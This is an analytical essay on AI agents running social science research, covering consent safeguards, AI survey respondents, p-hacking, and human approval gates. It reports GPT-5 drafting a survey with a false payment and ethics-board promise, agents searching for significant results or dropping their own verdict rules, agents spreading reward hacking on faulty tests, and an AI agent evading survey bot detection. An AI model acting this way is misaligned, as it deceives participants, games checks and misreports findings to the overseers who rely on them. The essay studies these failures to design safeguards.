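Agents shouldn't write the consent form. AI Village's *Research Robots* describes an informal trial in which several 2025 models tried to run an experiment on people. GPT-5 drafted a survey that promised a payment and cited an ethics review board, neither of which existed. The draft never reached participants, but the organisers had already stepped in over an earlier plan with similar promises. The agents eventually recruited 39 people but forgot to include the experimental condition. Current models are much more capable, but a false promise to a participant is serious enough to rule out by design. To prevent this, Auto-psych automatically inserts the approved consent text before the experiment and forbids the agent to write its own.

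Participants may also have a right to know that an agent designed the study. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs, in its *Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (2026), tells researchers to inform participants when AI has created study measures or influences interactions with them. The University of Michigan likewise expects consent materials to describe the AI's role, with more detail when that role is more significant.

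Deception and distress need explicit limits because expected information gain does not account for harm. If the most upsetting version of a story separates two theories best, the software will choose it. Deception can also enter a design unintentionally. In the leader game, the statement that a leader "chose to give 8 tokens" is true only if there is a leader. If an agent reuses the line with a made-up leader, it deceives the participants, who would normally be owed an explanation afterwards. The safest rule is to bar deception and sensitive topics unless a person has approved the exact wording.

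A spending limit should cover hourly pay as well as total spending. AutoCog's participants received $0.80 for six to eight minutes, or $6 to $8 an hour. An agent that adds questions without raising the payment lowers their hourly pay. The limit works best when set in the payment account, where a mistaken agent can't exceed it.

Limits can also weaken the science. Wehr and colleagues' system calculated that its third study needed 566 people, but it reused data from the first study, which had 288 participants, 277 of them with usable data. If money or ethics approval keeps a sample this far below its planned size, the researcher should decide whether the study is still worth doing.

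Finally, someone has to be able to stop recruitment while an experiment is running. When data collection finishes in under an hour, a person who checks messages once a day will be too late. Wehr and colleagues had two experimenters present throughout. When a study is stopped, it should close to new participants, and those who have started should still be paid.

### When the participants may be AI

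All of this assumes that the respondents are human. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested an AI agent that answers online surveys. It avoided detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. In an abstract available in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human.

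This is a particular problem for automated studies. If the theorist and the participants are both language models, the system may report an accurate theory of language models as a theory of people. A researcher who recruits people to check a simulation could also find good agreement for the wrong reason.

It is much less certain how common such responses are. Westwood told Mother Jones in January 2026 that at least 4% of responses in a recent experiment on a major survey platform were nonhuman. The damage depends on how the AI respondents behave. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points among people. If AI respondents ignore the message, the measured effect falls only to 9.6 points. If they all support the policy after reading the message and all oppose it otherwise, the measured effect rises to 13.6 points (0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 100). With AI respondents like these,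 a message with no effect on people would appear to raise support by 4 points.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the alarm goes beyond the evidence. They distinguish three situations:

- A person takes the survey but uses AI to help with some answers.
- A person gives an AI agent a link, and the agent completes the survey.
- An agent keeps an account on a survey platform and takes surveys without human involvement.

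Westwood demonstrated the second. Rothschild and colleagues say the third is far harder, because platforms such as Prolific follow each account over time, check devices and look for unusual patterns across surveys. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, and that the later estimate of contamination came without the questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis needed to check it.

One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their distinction is still useful, because passing the checks in one survey doesn't show that an agent could keep an account for months. But claims about the platforms' defences need evidence too, and Rothschild and colleagues themselves call for tests of whether agents can survive inside a real panel. Publishing working code for a fake respondent would be risky, so independent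 researchers may have to run such tests with the platforms.

The proposed remedies mostly check a person's history rather than their responses to a single survey. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) lists Westwood's suggestions, which include validating panel members over time, limiting how many surveys they take and checking their location. Verasight, which sells access to such a panel, also verifies phone numbers and compares members' details with public records. Pew recruits its panel from randomly selected home addresses. Westwood told Mother Jones that surveys like Pew's are probably still free of AI respondents.

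A verified panel makes fake respondents harder to create, but it can't stop a real member from asking a chatbot for the answers. It may also be too slow or expensive for a system that needs 40 new people every hour. One compromise is to let the agents run exploratory studies on ordinary online participants and save the verified panel for preregistered tests of their findings.

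## Automated analysis and report writing

After a study collects answers from people or simulated participants, someone has to decide what to compare, run the tests and write up the results. S-Researcher's agents do all of this unless the user intervenes, and several of their choices can lead them to report a chance difference as a finding.

### From records to report

The three runs of the leader game produced at least 1,800 simulated contributions. In the analysis module that Wang and colleagues describe, one agent combines the runs, calculates measures such as the average contribution, and summarises the data in words. The planning agent reads this summary and lists questions to investigate, giving a type of analysis and a measure for each. The statistical agent picks a method for each question, from a simple t-test, which compares two averages, to Bayesian methods. Another agent draws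 the figures, and the reviewing agent checks the statistical analysis and the figures.

The order of these steps is a problem because the planning agent chooses the questions after reading about the results. If the summary mentions that followers gave noticeably more after a forced gift of 8 tokens, the plan may include a test of exactly that difference. The p-value will then be too small, because it is valid only if the test was chosen without looking at the data. S-Researcher's design agents do name groups and tests before the simulation, but Wang and colleagues describe no step that requires the later plan to follow the earlier one. A researcher can compare the two plans and treat any test that appears only in the second as exploratory.

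The report module can also bias the report towards a finding. Its outline depends on the mode of reasoning, and for abductive studies such as the leader game it emphasises causal mechanisms. The writing agent may therefore describe a mechanism that the data don't support. The module then rewrites low-scoring sections until every score reaches its threshold.

When a language model rewrites a report until a reviewer's score reaches a threshold, a bad report can eventually pass by chance. Suppose a draft deserves a 3, the threshold is 4, and the reviewer's scores are normally distributed around the deserved score with a standard deviation of 0.5. The draft then has a 2.3% chance of passing each time it is scored. If rewriting changes the wording but not the quality, and each score is independent, the chance of passing within 30 rounds is about 50% (1 − 0.977³⁰). The reviewer is also a language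 model, so it may overlook the same mistakes as the writer or reward confident wording that doesn't improve the research. Limiting the number of rounds and publishing every score, not just the last, would help.

### What experts thought of the reports

Wang and colleagues had three experts read the complete report on each of their three studies. The experts gave 12 ratings from 1 to 5, covering the simulated scene, the experimental design, the analysis and the writing. The culture study averaged 3.89, the leader game 3.82 and the classroom study 3.47. The experts liked the clear questions, the logical flow and the choice of statistical methods. Their main complaints were shallow theory, little use of existing research and a lack of robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with other reasonable choices to see whether the result holds.

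Wang and colleagues think the classroom report scored lower because its three weak correlations were harder to interpret than the clearer patterns in the other studies. That is plausible, but a different group of three experts rated each report, so stricter raters could also explain the 0.4 gap. Nobody rated human-written reports on the same scale, so it is hard to say how good 3.8 is.

The ratings are also a poor measure of whether the conclusions are right. The culture report scored highest, although it was the only one that used no human data and its result differs from Axelrod's at the same settings. An expert would have had to look up Axelrod's results to notice the discrepancy.

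The missing robustness checks are the most serious complaint. A researcher can add references to a finished report, but rewriting it won't fix a result that depends on an arbitrary choice.

### Seventy-two versions of one study

Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among several defensible ways of running or analysing a study. Simulated participants add choices that don't exist with people. Suppose a researcher can use any of four language models, three temperatures (a setting for how random the model's choice of words is), three profile formats and two wordings of the question. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 versions of the same study. If the treatment has no effect and the versions are independent, the chance that at least one gives a significant result is:

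1 − 0.95⁷² = 0.975, or about 97%

Versions that share a model or a wording aren't independent, so the real chance is lower. But some differences between versions come from the models themselves, so simulating more participants won't remove them.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much the results of a simulation depend on how researchers set it up. The first study used 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on their gut feelings about Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated these people with language models in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic information and the number of questions per prompt. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations.

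Small changes were enough to alter the conclusion. These are the results for GPT-3.5 with full demographics and one question at a time:

| Temperature | Correlation between the questionnaires |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

A researcher could defend at least the first three settings, and would report a weak relationship with one and none with another.

Part of the mismatch with people comes from the small human sample. When Cummins split the 85 people in half, the correlation in one half typically differed from that in the other by 0.24, almost as much as the simulations differed from the human result (0.26). But the small sample doesn't explain why the simulations disagreed so much with one another. The range was just as wide among versions run at temperature 0, where the model's randomness is smallest.

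The second study repeated a test from the silicon sampling paper by Argyle and colleagues, which compared the relationships among 11 survey variables in people and in GPT-3. The original correlation between the two was 0.72. Cummins tried 66 versions of the test on 500 of the respondents, and the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across the 53 versions that gave usable answers to every item. A reader who saw only one version would trust silicon samples much more or less depending on which one it was.

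Copying the settings of a successful study isn't a solution either. GPT-3.5 with full demographics and a temperature of 1.5 did best in the second study, but in the first it did worse than about three quarters of the versions at recovering the relationship between the questionnaires. Cummins used models from 2023 to 2025, and the newer ones were not consistently better.

### Do agents look for significant results?

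Agents make it quick and easy to search through many analyses for a favourable result, and some people ask them to do so. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people analyse A/B tests, in which a company shows random groups of users different versions of a product. One user asked it, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" In a number of sessions the agent complied with such requests, for example by recommending that the user drop days with unfavourable results. Its developers now audit completed sessions for these searches.

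Agents also search for significant results when nobody specifies which result to find. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. They gave agents the data and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. A test fixed in advance would have been significant 5% of the time.

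The data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice. If these 18 measures were independent, reporting the one with the smallest p-value would give a significant result 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Luna must have searched further, for example through subgroups or different sets of control variables. The request for a compelling finding encouraged this, although the instructions also told agents to discuss how exploratory it was. Such requests are probably common, and researchers may not think of them as instructions to search.

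In other tests, the prompt changed an agent's conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. When the prompt told it to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it found support in 18 of 20, though its estimates barely changed. For OpenAI's Codex, the number of runs finding support rose only from 3 to 5.

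Claude Code reached the new verdicts mostly by leaving out its own rules. Half of its conclusions under the neutral prompt quoted a rule set in advance, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant, compared with 2 of 20 under the biased prompt. A researcher who checked the regressions but not the conclusion would have missed the problem.

Telling an agent to hold a belief can be enough to change its conclusions. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied the same immigration question with agents told to favour or oppose immigration, but also to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over 10 rounds and reported one. The two groups reached opposite conclusions on average, and the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with those views. A smaller gap remained when Miao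 and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

Alizadeh and colleagues also gave their agents an anti-immigration belief but found no clear change in the estimates. The tasks may explain the disagreement. Miao and colleagues gave their agents 10 rounds to steer the analysis and then made them choose a single result, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged the results of every analysis an agent ran. The two groups also used different models. Until someone tests this directly, it seems safest to keep the expected answer out of the prompt.

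### What a reviewing agent can miss

Reviewers can miss one-sided analyses because each one can be reasonable on its own. Miao and colleagues gave an AI reviewer a summary of each reported analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, and asked whether the analysis had a major methodological error. The reviewer passed 137 of 160. Human experts read 40 of them, and a majority passed 31. The fault lay in how the reported analyses were selected from 100 models, which the summaries didn't show.

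The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. Miao and colleagues call this moderate agreement, based on a measure designed for cases where most items pass. But two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random would also agree about 70% of the time (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22), so the result is weak evidence that the AI reviewer notices the same errors as people. The human experts didn't agree much with one another either.

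Even a reviewer that catches nearly every violation may not stop the spread of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid (2026) found this in 17 experiments with programming agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each problem came with a test containing a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

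When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw the cheat still cheated, nearly all of them after seeing it marked as rejected. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test.

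Something similar could happen in an automated study. An agent might drop the 5-token groups from the leader game to get a neater pattern, and the reviewer might reject the analysis. If other agents can still read the rejected code, one of them may reuse the idea in a form that the reviewer accepts. The obvious remedy is to remove rejected work from the shared record and give the task to a fresh agent. Vaid suggests testing whether removal works but has not yet done so.

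Warnings also worked less well once the cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 82% of agents cheated if the record already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the record had no label on it. A human reviewer's corrections may likewise have less effect after the system has approved an analysis.

These results come from programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results also depend on the model. Most agents ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Research agents may behave better or worse when they are tempted to adjust an analysis until it gives a significant p-value, which is harder to recognise as cheating than writing code to fool a test.

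### Plans that come before the results

Preregistration is the standard protection against searching for the best result. It works for studies of people because collecting their answers in advance takes considerable effort. With simulated participants, a researcher can run all 72 versions in an afternoon, choose the best one and register it the next day.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop a study on current models, register the exact prompts and settings, and run the final analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards. The registration has to define "suitable" precisely enough for an outsider to apply the rule, for instance by naming model families and a maximum share of invalid answers.

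They tested the idea on two labelling tasks with known answers. One was to judge whether peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. Across 20 models and 11 settings, about 73% of the settings that produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next. In a test that Thomas and colleagues had registered themselves, 6 of 7 did not. This is useful protection, but about a quarter of the false results survived, and it can't remove errors that models share, such as giving more uniform answers than people do.

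A registered plan should include the rule for reaching a verdict as well as the statistical test. In the leader game, the rule could be to conclude that intentions matter only if the effect of a forced gift is significant and exceeds a chosen number of tokens. This makes it easy to catch an agent that later omits the rule from its conclusion.

If the agent has already searched, Gunsilius and colleagues offer a correction that relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the data. They rerun it many times on random parts of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. Let p be the reported p-value. Let a be the share of reruns that choose the analysis when its p-value is at most p, and b the share when its p-value is higher. Then:

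corrected p = p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Suppose p is 0.01, and the agent chooses the analysis in 40% of favourable reruns but 4% of the others. The corrected value is 0.004 ÷ (0.004 + 0.0396) = 0.09, which is no longer significant. If the agent chose the analysis equally often in both cases, p would stay at 0.01.

In the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. But it took up to 640 reruns per analysis and made real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test fixed in advance. A researcher who knows the question beforehand should therefore register it.

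The correction also requires that the researcher not change the instructions after seeing any results. If someone reads the first analysis and then asks the agent to analyze only women, rerunning the agent cannot reproduce that person's decision. Human intervention at this stage can therefore introduce the same bias it is supposed to prevent.

Researchers can check simulated studies more easily by freezing the analysis code and rerunning the simulation with new random seeds. This exposes most patterns that were only noise in the first run, but not those that come from the choice of model or wording.

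### Reporting every version

Cummins recommends listing the plausible versions beforehand and showing all their results in a specification curve, a chart that sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each. For the leader game, 72 versions with 600 followers each would require 43,200 simulated followers, fewer than S-Researcher's engine can run at once. The chart would show whether the effect of a forced gift was positive in nearly all versions or only with one model.

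A simple table can serve the same purpose. Liu and colleagues print the scores from their test of simulated participants for all 40 combinations of model and participant description. The scores range from 0.36 to 0.59. They also note that one model was no longer available for part of the last study, so they used a newer one there. Without that note, a reader might have attributed the difference between the two models to the participant description.

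For analyses of existing data, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run many analyses and log them all. If 3 of 100 analyses give an effect at least as large as the published one, the estimated m-value is 0.03, and the published result is unusual even if its p-value is sound. The estimate depends on which analyses the agents consider reasonable, so someone who knows the subject should review the logged analyses.

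If human data are available, Cummins suggests choosing the settings on one half of the data and testing them on the other. This needs a large sample. With 85 people, the best settings matched the first half almost perfectly (0.169 against 0.165) but failed on the second (−0.02 against 0.36). With 500 people, the best settings' agreement fell only from 0.88 on the first half to 0.80 on the second.

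Fixed code removes some of an agent's choices. HLER's fixed procedures, for example, stop an agent from inventing a new estimator when the first result is disappointing. Code can also check the finished text. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, comes with scripts that recalculate 52 numbers from the released data and compare them with the printed ones. Such a check would catch a writing agent's misquoted results, but not wrong conclusions drawn from correctly quoted ones.

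### Disclosing who did what

Disclosures of AI use vary in detail. In their statement, Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge using GPT and Claude models for help with mathematical proofs, coding, editing and proofreading, but do not explain how they checked the models' work. *The Granularity Gap* is more specific, stating that Claude edited the prose and wrote the analysis scripts, while the author designed the study, chose the statistical model, interpreted the results and reviewed all the generated code.

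For *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, Claude Code ran experiments, helped interpret the results, proposed follow-up experiments and drafted text. The authors made the design and statistical decisions and take full responsibility for the paper. They also distinguish this help from the use of models for measurement, such as grading answers. Studies with simulated participants should likewise list the models that play participants separately from those that help with the research.

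A disclosure for a study like the leader game could follow its stages. The details in this example are invented:

| Stage | What agents did | What the researcher did |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Wrote the protocol and proposed six conditions | Reworded the forced gift before the first run |
| Simulation | Ran 600 followers three times, with a named model version and temperature | Read 30 complete records |
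| Analysis | Ran 14 tests, 2 of them from the registered plan | Checked the code for those 2 |
| Report | Drafted every section and passed review in the fourth round | Compared all numbers with the output and rewrote the conclusion |

The most informative entry is the number of tests, because 2 significant results out of 2 planned tests are stronger evidence than 2 out of 14. The right-hand column also makes it easier to assign responsibility. If nobody checked the other 12 tests, the table should record that, and the report's main claim should not rest on them.

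## Requiring human approval before a study proceeds

If the researcher in that disclosure had never looked at the study, S-Researcher would still have finished the report, whereas HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research) would have stopped at the first gate to wait for human approval. Zhu and colleagues built HLER to analyse existing surveys and registers, so it needs no participants, human or simulated. The remaining places where a study can go wrong are the question, the causal argument, the calculations and the write-up.

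Eight agents work in sequence, and a researcher has to make a decision at three points:

1. The data audit agent lists the variables in the dataset.
2. The profiling agent summarises them, including missing values and correlations.
3. The question agent proposes questions that the data could answer. At the first gate, the researcher chooses one.
4. The construction agent builds the sample.
5. The identification agent examines whether the design can support a causal claim. At the second gate, the researcher reviews the strategy.
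6. The estimation agent runs the analysis.
7. The drafting agent writes the paper.
8. The review agent criticises the draft. At the third gate, the researcher decides whether to approve it for publication.

In HLER, a language model proposes the questions, criticises the design and writes the text. Fixed code builds the sample and calculates the estimates, and HLER saves the scripts so that anyone can rerun them. A run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs about $0.80 to $1.50 in model fees.

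Some of HLER's advantage comes from what the model knows about the data rather than from human decisions. *HLER* reports that in the system's first evaluation, 69 of 79 proposed questions were feasible when the model had the audit and the profile, compared with 34 of 82 when it had only the dataset's name and a broad topic.

### How the gates resemble preregistration

Zhu and colleagues base their comparison of gates with preregistration on the order of decisions. The researcher chooses the question before any estimates exist and approves the identification strategy before seeing the final estimates. Publication then requires a separate decision.

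The resemblance is incomplete. In the version *HLER* describes, the profiling agent calculates correlations between pairs of variables before the question agent proposes anything. If insured people in the data have less inflammation, that pattern can already be in the model's input when it suggests studying insurance and inflammation. The AI reviewer can also request more analyses after the results are in.

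A researcher who dislikes a result can also run the study again, since twenty runs cost at most $30. Publicly registering the number of runs would make repeated attempts harder to hide.

### How much attention a gate deserves

Zhu and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out how a researcher should divide limited attention. For each block of work, such as choosing the question, the researcher has one unit of attention. A share λ goes to that block's gate, and the remaining 1 − λ goes to general oversight of the whole study. The quality of the work is then:

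ln(quality) = ln(base quality) + ψZ(1 − λ) − χn × e^(−ψAλ)

- n is the number of candidate outputs the agent produces, such as draft questions.
- χ describes how similar the candidates are in quality. A higher value means they are more alike.
- ψA is the productivity of attention at the gate.
- ψZ is the productivity of general oversight.

The last term is a coordination burden, the cost of dealing with many candidates, and attention at the gate reduces it. Quality is highest when a little more attention at the gate gains exactly as much as it loses elsewhere:

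χnψA × e^(−ψAλ) = ψZ

Solving for λ gives the best share:

λ* = (1/ψA) ln(χnψA/ψZ)

The gate gets no attention if the result is negative and all of it if the result is above 1. If χ = 2, ψA = 3 and ψZ = 6, the fraction inside the logarithm equals n, so λ* = ln(n) ÷ 3.

| Candidate outputs | Share of attention for the gate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.54 |
| 20 | About 1 |

These parameter values are only illustrative, since Zhu and colleagues don't estimate any of them. The result sensibly implies that a gate deserves more attention when there is more to choose from. The assumption that the burden grows with χ is less convincing, because it makes similar candidates harder to deal with than varied ones, and one might expect the opposite.

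Zhu and colleagues describe λ = 0 as full automation, but in their formula the researcher still spends all their attention on general oversight. With five candidates and the values above, ln(quality) is 4 below its base level at λ = 0 and 10 below it with no oversight of any kind. At the best λ, it is 0.8 above the base level.

The comparison arm of their experiment had no human oversight, so it can't show whether approval gates are a better use of attention than general supervision, which is the question the model addresses.

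In the model, λ* doesn't depend on how well the language model knows a type of data. Zhu and colleagues still expect gates to prevent the most failures where it knows the data least, because more of its work there falls below an acceptable standard. But if the data were so unfamiliar that every run failed with or without gates, the gates would prevent none of those failures.

### The 280-run experiment

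Zhu and colleagues fixed the design of the experiment in advance. They ran HLER and an unconstrained version 100 times each, with 25 runs on each of four datasets. They used another 80 runs to test HLER's components separately. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with identical prompts for the reasoning agents they shared. In the unconstrained version, the model also wrote the code for the data and the estimates, and each stage led to the next without human approval.

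Three economists or quantitative social scientists rated every run without knowing which version had produced it. They judged whether the data could answer the question, whether the causal argument was credible, and whether the text matched the results. A run failed a criterion if at least two raters judged that it did.

| Criterion | Unconstrained runs that failed | HLER runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
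| Feasibility | 63% | 17% |
| Identification | 69% | 35% |
| Consistency | 71% | 22% |
| Counted as a failure overall | 72% | 16% |

HLER failed less often on every dataset. Zhu and colleagues estimated how familiar the model was with each dataset by counting the results for the dataset's name in PubMed, a database of medical research.

| Dataset | PubMed results | Unconstrained failures | HLER failures |
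|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% |
| Population register from Liaoning, about 1749–1909 | 2 | 88% | 16% |

The gap was largest for the Liaoning register, at 72 percentage points, as the model predicts. But it was smallest for the second least familiar dataset, which doesn't fit the prediction. With only 25 runs per cell, the register's gap would exceed the average of the other three by this much about one time in 13 by chance. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, which seems right.

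The raters also gave each failed run one main type of failure.

| Main type of failure | Unconstrained | HLER |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references or facts | 21 | 3 |
| Text that doesn't match the results | 18 | 3 |
| Infeasible question | 17 | 4 |
| Identification | 15 | 5 |
| Data processing or code | 1 | 1 |

Zhu and colleagues think the last row confirms that fixed code is reliable. But the unconstrained version, in which the language model wrote that code itself, also had only one such failure. Coding errors may have been more common than this, since a run with several faults is counted only under the most serious one.

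### Counting a stopped study as a success

If a researcher at a gate refused to approve a study because of a flaw, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a successful containment, not a failure. This explains why HLER's overall failure rate in the first results table is lower than its rate for any of the three criteria, which would be impossible if every run that failed a criterion also counted as an overall failure.

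The main example is a study of China's rural health insurance scheme and inflammation. HLER proposed comparing rural residents, who gained insurance, with urban residents, who didn't. This design assumes that inflammation would have changed in the same way in both groups without the scheme (parallel trends). The fixed code tested this assumption on the years before the scheme and found a clear violation (t = −4, p < 0.001). Early drafts understated the problem and suggested that a smaller sample might solve it. Later rounds of AI review treated it as serious, and the researcher refused to approve the paper at the publication gate.

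Zhu and colleagues argue that HLER's purpose is to keep unreliable claims from going forward, not to turn every idea into a publishable paper. This is reasonable. An economist who drops a study after finding that its central assumption is false has done the job properly, and it would be strange to give that decision as low a score as publishing the result.

The comparison favors HLER because only HLER could stop a run, and stopping a bad study counted as a success. A gate that rejected every study would have a failure rate of zero. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many runs the researchers stopped, or whether any of those studies were sound.

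The published figures imply that between 35 and 74 of HLER's 100 runs had a defect. The minimum is 35 because that many runs failed on identification, and the total would reach 74 (17 + 35 + 22) only if no run failed on more than one criterion. The true number is probably much closer to 35, since failures in the unconstrained runs overlapped almost completely. The failure rate on identification fell from 69% to 35%, which is a substantial improvement but a much smaller one than the fall from 72% to 16% suggests.

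The raters were also imperfectly blinded. They judged gate decisions as well as papers, and a record that ends with a person refusing approval must have come from a version with gates.

A fairer test would let both versions stop a study. The unconstrained version could have an AI reviewer that can reject papers, and the raters could judge every draft, including the rejected ones. This would show how many bad studies each version let through and how many good ones it stopped.

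In the insurance study, the violation appeared at the second gate, the identification stage, where a researcher is supposed to assess the causal argument, yet the study continued through several drafts. A line of code that checked the test result would have halted the study sooner, although someone would still have had to decide what counts as failing.

A second case shows that review can be useful without ending in refusal. HLER found that older people with urban employee insurance spent more on outpatient care. But people often move into this insurance when they retire, and they may retire because they are ill. After review, the paper presented the result as an association instead of an effect of insurance and toned down its policy claims.

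### Fixed code or human gates?

HLER differs from the unconstrained version in its fixed code and its gates. Zhu and colleagues separated the effects of the two in the additional 80 runs, which used the two Chinese health surveys. Each cell of the table contains 20 runs.

| | No gates | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the code | 70% failed | 45% failed |
| Fixed code | 35% failed | 20% failed |

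Fixed code alone halved the failure rate, from 70% to 35%. Approval gates alone reduced it to 45%. Adding gates to fixed code reduced it from 35% to 20%, or from 7 failed runs to 4. The 95% interval for this difference ranges from about 12 points worse to 42 points better, so the experiment can't establish that gates help once the code is fixed. Detecting a real difference of this size with the usual 80% probability would take about 140 runs per condition.

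Across the combined rows, 13 of 40 runs with gates failed, compared with 21 of 40 without them, a difference just short of significance. For fixed code the figures are 11 and 23, a significant difference. The coding rule also favours the gates here, because only runs with gates could end in a successful refusal.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that code and gates contribute independently and may strengthen each other. Removing both raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, while the increases from removing each one separately add up to 40. The evidence for the second claim is therefore a 10-point difference, or two runs out of 20. The researchers call this result exploratory.

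A research group with little time should therefore probably start by reusing fixed code across studies instead of having a model write new code for each one. This requires no attention during the study, and the evidence for it is stronger. However, a mistake in fixed code affects every study that uses it, not just one.

### What people catch when they check AI research

Zhu and colleagues treated each approval gate as a yes-or-no decision. They did not measure the time and attention spent at the gates or test whether two researchers would have made the same decision. Other studies suggest that a person at a gate can easily miss a serious error.

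In controlled trials of peer review of human work, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that experimenters had inserted, and training helped little, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Checking AI research may be harder. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to check an AI-written paper with 36 planted errors, after removing the most obvious ones. The four researchers who had only the paper and its code reported 21 problems in total, and only one matched a planted error.

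The other four could also question an audit agent, a language model with access to the full research record. They found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 in the group without the agent. The average reviewer with the agent still missed about 90% of the errors. The groups were tiny, and the researchers without the agent weren't allowed to use any AI, which most people now would.

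The research record seems to matter as much as the AI that reads it. In another test, Queen and colleagues altered 25 of 50 claims and asked an AI auditor to find them. They scored it with F1, which rewards finding altered claims without flagging sound ones and has a maximum of 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with the research record and 0.268 with only the report. If researchers see only a polished summary before approving a study, they therefore lack most of what they need to check it.

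AI help doesn't always improve checking. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which 288 researchers tried to reproduce published social science results and find errors in them. Teams assisted by ChatGPT had no measurable advantage over human-only teams and found fewer major errors. An earlier version, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, puts the difference at 0.7 major errors per team. AI-led teams found 1.1 fewer than human-only teams.

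The two results may differ because the audit agent used newer models and had a record designed for searching, whereas ChatGPT was a general assistant. The larger experiment is still a reason not to assume that every AI helper makes reviewers more careful.

AI reviewers also tend to miss omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by criticising everything. The missed omissions suggest that a researcher deciding whether to approve a study could have several AI reviewers look for mistakes in the text and spend their own time looking for missing information.

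### Confidence and time

People often don't know when they have checked badly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

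Time spent on a task was a much better indicator than confidence of whether participants resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of this difference is the time it takes to fix a defect. Python skill also helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

A visible failure made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but they suggest that a reviewer who has just approved several good studies is less likely to catch a bad one.

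Automation also leaves less time for each decision. One copy of HLER, running continuously, could produce about 20 studies in an eight-hour day. With three gates per study, reviewers would have to make 60 decisions, or one every eight minutes. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Farach et al. (2026) describe teams that used AI to write an empirical paper under a deadline and produced material faster than they could evaluate it together. Slowing the agents to their reviewers' pace would waste little, because a run costs about a dollar.

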